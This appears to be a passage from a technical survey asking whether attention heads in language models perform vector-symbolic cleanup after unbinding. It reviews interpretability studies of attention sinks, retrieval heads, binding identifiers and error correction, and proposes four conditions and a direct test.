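where s₀ is the first token's score and L is the log-sum-exp of all the other scores. If no other token scores well and L falls to 3 below s₀, the output shrinks to about 5% of its full size. This gives the head a way to signal that nothing matched, as Plate wanted from a cleanup memory.

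A gate of this kind also makes the 90% count misleading. Suppose the sink has 90% of the weight, one other token has 8%, and the rest share 2%. The count is one, the same as for perfect retrieval of the first token, but the head returns a faint blend of the other tokens, with 80% of the blend's weight on one of them.

Researchers disagree about whether the sink's value is really negligible. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure what each token adds to the output o as

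c = a · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(v, o)

where a is the token's attention weight and v its value after the output projection. Within a head, these contributions add up to one, and a token that pulls against the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token had a large weight but a very small contribution. Its value pointed away from those of the other tokens, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that it actively cancels weakly supported content. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a further view, that the sink carries global information about the input. On none of these accounts is the first token a clean version of what the query contains.

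### Retrieval heads

Some heads do look up distant content. To find them, Zhou, Li and colleagues placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head sent from the later copy to the earlier one. Only a minority of heads scored highly, and almost all of those were in the second half of the model. The researchers labelled the 210 highest-scoring of the 1,536 heads, including the three in the table above, as retrieval heads.

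They then limited all the other heads to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192, and retrained the model briefly. Accuracy hardly changed. Keeping only 10% of heads as retrieval heads instead of 15% lowered the score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 88.2 to 79.3. This is good evidence that long-range lookup depends on a small group of heads, and it is stronger than evidence from attention weights alone because it shows what happens when heads lose access to distant tokens.

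However, these heads are not always sharp. Zhou, Li and colleagues report that the same head can switch between broad and narrow retrieval. It took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the attention weight when the query was the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, while two tokens received 96.6% of the weight for a query about a single planted fact.

The matching also seems to use few dimensions. Queries and keys have 128 entries, but a learned projection to 16 found over 90% of the relevant tokens. Few vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another in 16 dimensions, as the labels of a VSA need to be. Among 64,000 random 16-dimensional keys, the nearest would typically have a cosine above 0.8 with any query, so a query with ordinary unbinding noise would nearly always match the wrong key. Trained keys are not random, and the final attention weights still use all 128 entries, but the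 random-codebook calculations are a poor guide to these heads.

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, found a simpler kind of lookup in GPT-2 small, a much older model. Three heads in its first two layers detect whether a word has occurred before. When a word was repeated, these heads put 45% to 48% of its attention on the first occurrence, compared with less than 1% on a random earlier position when the word was new. One head also responded to synonyms, 29% as strongly as to repeated words, much as a cleanup memory might confuse similar codebook entries.

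When Balogh held text length constant, he found that a fourth head attends to the preceding text regardless of its content. It had first seemed to fit the same description as the other three because its rate of false matches rose with the number of different words in the text, as the theory of a limited memory predicts. But the texts with more different words were also longer. For the other three heads, he tested what they match but not which vectors they return.

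### Concentration and cleanup

By Balogh's classification, 11 heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to the previous token. Such a head can put nearly all its attention on one token without comparing the content of any two vectors. Even a retrieval head that finds the right token by its key cleans up only the address, meaning the choice of token, so any noise in the value it returns remains.

Conversely, a head can clean up a vector while its attention is diffuse. The one-layer denoiser of Smart and colleagues learned to recover the centre of a cluster from a context of 500 vectors in eight clusters. Even if it spread all its attention evenly over the right cluster, it would take about 56 vectors to account for 90% of the weight. This would count as a medium metastable state under the BERT scheme, although the head returns nearly the best possible estimate.

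*Attention over noisy examples* (2026) reports a similar result for an exponential Hopfield network that stores only noisy examples of hidden patterns. One soft attention step from a new example could recover the underlying pattern. Repeating the update usually led to one of the stored examples instead, unless the noise in the data set was very low. Converging to a single stored example is worse cleanup here because that example is itself noisy.

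Attention weights also leave out the values. Bricken and Pehlevan found that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 can have very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 adds twice as much to the output as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures of token importance in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted the values of the tokens each measure ranked highest, leaving the sinks in place. Their contribution weights identified the tokens that mattered most for prediction, and raw attention weights did worst. But these contribution weights compare a token's value only with the combined output of all the heads in its layer. Detecting cleanup would require comparing a head's output with the clean vector it is supposed to restore.

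## Evidence for cleanup after unbinding in language models

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but not whether it restores a noisy vector. To find that out, researchers have to examine the vectors themselves, or change them and see what happens. Several groups have done this in language models, mostly to learn how models tie items to roles or how well they tolerate errors. None of them tested attention heads for VSA cleanup as such, so the four conditions below do not come from their studies. They follow from the procedure in the first section, and a head has to meet all four to count as performing cleanup after unbinding:

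- **Trace.** One vector holds several bound pairs.
- **Extraction.** An earlier step unbinds a noisy filler from that vector.
- **Comparison.** The head compares the noisy filler with clean candidates.
- **Restoration.** The head's output is closer to the right candidate than its input was, and this remains true when researchers add noise.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. If every vector holds a single item, there is nothing to unbind. If the head's query is an address, such as "the second person mentioned", the head can return a clean vector without receiving a noisy one. A fixed matrix can also make a vector cleaner without choosing between candidates. Finally, a head with a clean output may have had a clean input, so the test needs added noise.

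### Several bound pairs in one vector

The best evidence concerns the trace condition. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether vectors in trained models have the form of Smolensky's tensor product representation. They generated 29,645 sentences like "the carpenter will see the magician" from 77 occupations and five verbs. For each sentence they recorded the last layer's vector at the full stop, where a language model has processed all the words. They then trained an encoder to predict this vector from the sentence's three role-filler pairs:

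h = W vec(Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b

The encoder learns a vector f for each filler and a vector r for each role. The operation vec writes the resulting table as one long vector, and W and b map it into the model's space. Zhang and McCoy also fitted embedding models, whose training teaches them to summarise a text in one vector. The fits explain the following shares of the variance on sentences the encoder had not seen:

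| Model | Type | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that language models score lower because their training doesn't specifically reward them for summarising the sentence at the full stop.

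These numbers are weaker evidence of binding than they seem. For the language models, the encoder's filler vectors have 256 entries and its role vectors have four, while there are only 82 fillers and three roles. All the possible pairs can therefore be linearly independent, in which case W can map each pair to any vector. The encoder is then no more restricted than a list of 159 unrelated vectors, such as one for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object". A good fit therefore shows that the contributions of the three slots add up, as they do in a superposition, but not that the model builds "actor as subject" from separate vectors for "actor" and "subject".

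A better test uses combinations missing from the encoder's training, because a list of unrelated vectors would have no entry for them. Zhang and McCoy report that their fits generalise to such combinations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found the same with a similar method. For instance, their encoder could handle "scientist" as a subject after seeing the word only in other roles. They obtained close approximations for seven language models and studied GPT-OSS-20B in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

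They also edited a network's vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that a single vector can hold several bound pairs and that later computation depends on them, at least for short inputs with a known structure.

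### Who does the unbinding

Zhang and McCoy turned their fitted encoder into a probe, a tool that reads information out of a model's vectors. The probe first applies an approximate inverse of W to recover the table of bound pairs. It then multiplies the table by an unbinding vector uⱼ, whose dot product is about one with role j and about zero with the other roles. Finally it takes the dot product of the result with every known filler and picks the highest. Everything before that choice is linear, so it fits into one matrix (apart from a constant offset):

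W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

where F has the filler vectors as its rows, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the approximate inverse. For EmbeddingGemma, the probe identified the subject, verb and object at least 99.8% of the time. For ModernBERT, its accuracy was between 90% and 98%, compared with 96% to 100% for probes that Zhang and McCoy trained directly. Probes built this way for the language models also largely matched trained ones.

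This is a complete VSA readout, with unbinding followed by an argmax over a codebook, but it runs outside the model. Being able to extract a filler this way doesn't mean that the model extracts it.

Zhang and McCoy came closer to the model's own computation with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The model had to complete prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the answer is "linguist". Instead of taking the replacement vector from a second run, they constructed it by swapping the filler in the subject role:

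h_new = h − W vec((f_old − f_new) r_subjectᵀ)

Across all layers and positions, the effects correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three language models.

That near-perfect match doesn't show that the model unbinds the subject from a vector that holds several pairs. Patching had its main effect at the subject word in early layers and at the last token in late ones. The subject word comes before the verb and the object, so its vector can't contain all three pairs, and the vector at the last token may hold little besides the answer. The edit by McCoy and colleagues is more informative. The network treated "clever" as describing the lawyer, so something after the edited vector must have used the role of "clever", though the edit doesn't identify which component did.

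It is also unclear how noisy an extracted filler would be. Tensor-product unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, and Zhang and McCoy made their role vectors long enough to allow this. Three pairs are also few for a vector with thousands of entries. The encoder leaves 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models unexplained. This remainder could act as noise, but it could also be information about the sentence that the three pairs leave out.

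Small recurrent networks provide a clearer case of a crowded vector. Zhang and McCoy trained some to copy or reverse lists of six items. The first half of each network has to compress the whole list into one vector, and the second half produces the output from that vector. When Zhang and McCoy replaced this vector with the encoder's approximation, the networks still got 99.97% of the answers right. In one case the approximation missed 17% of the variance, but the network made no errors. In another, a linear probe identified the first item only 59% of the time, but the network never got it wrong. The second half must therefore do more than linear unbinding. It may well include something like cleanup, but these networks have no attention heads.

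### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, used an actual VSA to decode language models. They gave six models analogies such as "Denmark:krone=Mexico:" and condensed the last token's vectors from the second half of the layers into one. A feed-forward network with 55 to 71 million parameters then translated this vector into a VSA code of 4,096 +1s and −1s. Its training target for the example was

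**denmark** ⊙ **krone** + **mexico** ⊙ **peso**

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a final step keeps only the sign of each entry. The codebook has 2,996 random vectors. Unbinding with **mexico** should give a noisy **peso**, which a codebook lookup then identifies.

On average, the probe found the right answer in 83% of cases, and in 76% it recovered exactly the answer and its key (here "peso" and "Mexico"). It found no concept at all in 12% of cases. Bronzini and colleagues broke these failures down by type for two of the models. The probe failed far more often on mathematical analogies than on any other type, finding nothing in about 90% of them.

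All the VSA operations take place after the language model has finished. The translating network produces the bound pairs because it is trained to output them, whatever form the model's own vectors take. The researchers then do the unbinding and cleanup. Success shows that the model's vectors contain enough information to construct the code, which is a much weaker claim than that the vectors share the code's structure.

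Even that information may come partly from the translating network. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to") but used the same word pairs, so the network could have learned that Mexico goes with "peso". Llama 4 Scout's top five predictions did not include the right word in nearly half of its cases, yet the probe found the answer and its key in 70% of them. Bronzini and colleagues think the model encodes the answer but often fails to produce it, for reasons such as the way it splits text into tokens. However, the probe could also find the answer if the translating network had memorised the pairs. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that the one-way translation rules out causal tests, although they also tried steering a model's text with a two-way version. The probe is therefore useful for reading models, but it provides no evidence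 that an attention head performs cleanup.

### Binding identifiers

Causal experiments on binding show more directly what language models do with roles and fillers. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that "Alice" and "France" share one abstract identifier, while "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. Li and Webb later looked for this mechanism in small models.

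In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the vector at each word is a sum of two parts, one for the word and one for the identifier:

vector for attribute a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

To test this, they averaged over 500 samples to find the difference between the two identifiers, then added it to one country and subtracted it from the other. If the account is right, this should make the model give Alice's country for Bob and the reverse. They did the same for the people, and for both at once, which should leave the original pairing intact. The table shows accuracy under the original pairing in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

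| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher in every condition. The identifiers also worked across tasks. With three pairs, identifiers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own identifiers and 31% for random vectors.

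These effects are large and specific, but the mechanism doesn't meet the trace condition. Each word's vector combines one item with one identifier, and the pairs stay at separate positions in the text, so the model never has to extract a country from a vector that contains several. It compares identifiers, so the retrieval is a lookup by pointer. This fits Dhayalkar's reading of attention as unbinding better than it fits filler cleanup.

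The identifiers might still undergo address cleanup. Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs artificial identifiers and found that accuracy was high when the identifiers were far apart but fell to chance when they were close together. They speculate that some attention heads compare the identifiers, and a softmax over dot products would confuse ones that are close together. But mixtures of identifiers also worked as identifiers, so the model doesn't seem to replace each identifier with the closest one from a fixed list. Since each person and country received matching artificial identifiers, the query was never a corrupted version of its key.

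The tolerance for random vectors has a simpler explanation than cleanup. A random vector in thousands of dimensions has only a tiny component in the few directions that hold the identifiers. A head whose query and key matrices project onto only those directions would remove nearly all of the noise without choosing between candidates.

### Three types of heads in Llama3-70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced a similar computation to individual heads. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB rule and the first two tokens of a third, all with arbitrary tokens. The model completed 95% of these correctly, using three types of heads:

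- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example and output the role of the last one, "A" or "B".
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the roles in the earlier examples to predict the role that comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the incomplete example and return it.

They identified the first two types with pairs of prompts in which the same token played "A" in one and "B" in the other. If copying a head's output between the prompts pushes the model towards the other rule's answer, the head carries the role. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens. Only a small share of the model's heads had much effect in either test. Removing the most influential heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the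 least influential heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all were gone.

The symbolic induction heads differ from the ordinary induction heads that earlier researchers found, which locate a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The scores for the two types correlated at only 0.13.

The final retrieval is again a lookup by pointer. Yang and colleagues compare it to dereferencing in programming, where a program uses the address of a piece of data to fetch the data. In their account, the query of a retrieval head represents a role, its keys represent the roles of earlier tokens, and its values represent the tokens themselves. The head never receives a noisy copy of the answer, so it doesn't meet the extraction condition. (Retrieval heads are not the only solution. Li and Webb's models, which they trained from scratch on a similar task,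 rotate the vector at the last position until the right token lies where the output layer reads it.)

The evidence points slightly against the roles also undergoing cleanup. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across prompts and found that the symbol abstraction heads' outputs depended mainly on the role but also, to some extent, on the token. A lookup in a codebook of clean roles would have removed this dependence on the token, but it was still present in the outputs of the symbolic induction heads.

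### A pointer to the answer itself

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 groups, written in the form "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They found that the models use three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer gives the group's place in the list, a lexical pointer gives the word in the question, and a reflexive pointer identifies the answer word itself.

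To separate the three pointers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector at the last position from another prompt, just before retrieval, and designed the prompts so that each pointer would lead to a different answer. In the middle of the list, the positional pointer accounted for only about 20% of the answers. In one two-billion-parameter model, a formula combining all three pointers predicted the distribution of answers with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

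The reflexive pointer is the closest thing to filler cleanup in this literature. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", because the model reads from left to right. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "tea", extract a pointer to "Tim" from its vector, and use the pointer to find "Tim". The vector for "tea" thus contains information about at least two words. One step extracts the pointer, which identifies one of these words, and a later attention step matches it with the words in the text. If the pointer were a noisy copy of "Tim", the model would meet the extraction and comparison conditions.

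Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector held the answer or only a pointer to it. They inserted the vector for "cod" from just before retrieval into a prompt that did not contain the word, and the model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they inserted the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, so the model was not just suppressing words absent from the prompt. They conclude that the earlier vector held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the new prompt.

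This is strong evidence that the vector did not yet contain the answer in a usable form, but it doesn't fully rule out cleanup. A cleanup memory whose codebook is the context would also fail for an absent word. The output layer, however, compares the final vector with the whole vocabulary, so a copy of "cod" as noisy as the unbound vector in the first section's worked example might have been enough to pick the right word, if it was in the encoding that the output layer uses. The pointer is therefore either an address or a copy of the word in some other encoding. The experiment changes the entire vector at one position and doesn't measure how noisy the pointer is or how clean a particular head's output is.

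### Do later layers restore perturbed vectors?

The restoration condition requires evidence that a vector becomes cleaner, but the binding experiments measure the model's answers. Other studies perturb the residual stream and measure how much of the change remains in later layers or in the output.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes interpolating between the vectors of two prompts after the first layer. The output hardly changes at first and then switches abruptly. These stable regions are absent in untrained models, and their boundaries become sharper with training and in larger models. A cleanup memory behaves the same way, since its output stays constant until a different stored pattern becomes the best match, but so does any network that makes sharp distinctions.

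Models tolerate perturbations in some directions much better than equally large perturbations in others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee about sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few learned features. Replacing an early vector with such an approximation changed the output more than replacing it with a random vector the same distance from the original.

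Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured this systematically in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. According to theory, a network that computes with many superposed features must suppress small interference while preserving the features. It should therefore react more strongly to a perturbation along a single feature than to an equally large one spread over several. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which the activations at the second-to-last layer changed by more than a threshold. Their candidate features were mostly differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

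They modelled the reaction as a function of

Σᵢ wᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ

where vᵢ is the size of the perturbation along feature i and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. With p = 2 and equal sensitivities, only the total size of the perturbation matters. A higher p means that the model reacts specifically to individual features. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, p was about 2.3 for the matched-prompt directions, and in the control tests it was about 2 for random ones.

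The difference is consistent but small. If a model is equally sensitive to two features, an even mixture of them must move 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single feature to cross the threshold, measured by the sine of the angle. For p = 2.3, that is only 5% further. An argmax over a codebook would depend only on the larger component, so the mixture would have to move 41% further. The result supports a mild form of error correction across the whole network, much weaker than the sharp selection of a cleanup memory. Because the measurement covers everything between layer 2 and the second-to-last layer, it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward layers.

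*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) follows an injected vector through the layers. After the injection, the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams gradually rises back towards one. This can happen without any correction, because the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. If the error is perpendicular to the undisturbed stream and equally long, the cosine is 0.71. If the stream then grows to four times its length and the error stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.97. This growth doesn't affect a second measurement, the component of the difference along the injected direction. That component decays exponentially, so later layers must be writing something that cancels it, although some of the error may move into other directions.

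### Recovery without feed-forward layers

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on which layers are responsible. Garg and Beck trained transformers without feed-forward layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences, then tested them with between 10% and 90% of the numbers deleted or replaced. The models often still gave the right answer, so feed-forward layers are not necessary for this kind of recovery.

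However, no single head seems to be responsible. In the ten-layer model, Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer at a time, and accuracy averaged over the layers they tested stayed close to normal. This result is hard to reconcile with a dedicated cleanup head, although averaging could hide one important layer. They conclude that recovery depends on information that accumulates in the residual stream over many layers.

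They also replaced the vectors of the corrupted run with those of an intact run, one position at a time. In the first layer, the replacement had about 20 times more effect at the corrupted positions than at the others. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had almost no effect at the corrupted positions and mattered at intact ones instead. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the last position. Either the corrupted vectors had become clean early, or the model had stopped using them. The second explanation is plausible for number sequences, because a few intact terms are often enough to work out the rule. The model would then be bypassing the damage without repairing it.

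At the last position, the vectors did resemble those of the intact run more closely when the model succeeded. The cosine similarity between the two runs' vectors distinguished successes from failures with a score of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model that gets the right answer tends to produce a similar vector there, regardless of how it got the answer.

Garg and Beck repeated much of the analysis on five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions with deleted, substituted or misspelled words. The effect of the replacement again moved from corrupted to intact positions. In these models they measured only the output of whole layers, which combines attention and feed-forward contributions, so the result for attention-only models may not carry over.

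They also tested how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of the corruption on the output. The approximation was accurate in all cases for small steps towards the corrupted vector. For the full step, its error was six to eight times larger when the model failed than when it recovered. A softmax lookup would behave similarly, because its response is almost flat near a stored pattern and steep near the boundary with another. Fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences made the response closer to linear, and accuracy then fell to 50% at a corruption level of 90% instead of 40%. Neither result shows that the model has a set of clean candidates or compares the corrupted vector with them.

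### The conditions side by side

| Study | Several pairs in one vector | Noisy filler extracted | Comparison with clean candidates | Output closer to the clean vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and McCoy, McCoy and colleagues | Good evidence for short sentences | By the probe; in the model, only indirect evidence | By the probe | Not tested |
| Bronzini and colleagues | In the translated code | By the probe | By the probe | Not tested |
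| Feng and Steinhardt | No, one item and one identifier | No | Of identifiers | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Not tested | No, a role | Of roles | Not tested |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Possibly | A pointer to the filler | With words in the text | Not tested |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, for the whole network |
| Garg and Beck | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, for the whole network |

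No study here tests all four conditions on one head. The rows can't be combined into a single positive case, because they concern different models, tasks and components. Smart and colleagues' one-layer denoiser meets only the comparison and restoration conditions.

Researchers could test for cleanup directly with existing methods. The encoders of Zhang and McCoy provide estimates of the clean filler vectors, and activation patching can find the heads that read a crowded vector. Researchers could then add noise to one filler in that vector and measure the cosine with the clean filler before and after each head. To distinguish cleanup from lookup by pointer, they would also need to change the filler, keep its role and position fixed, and check whether the head's attention follows the filler.
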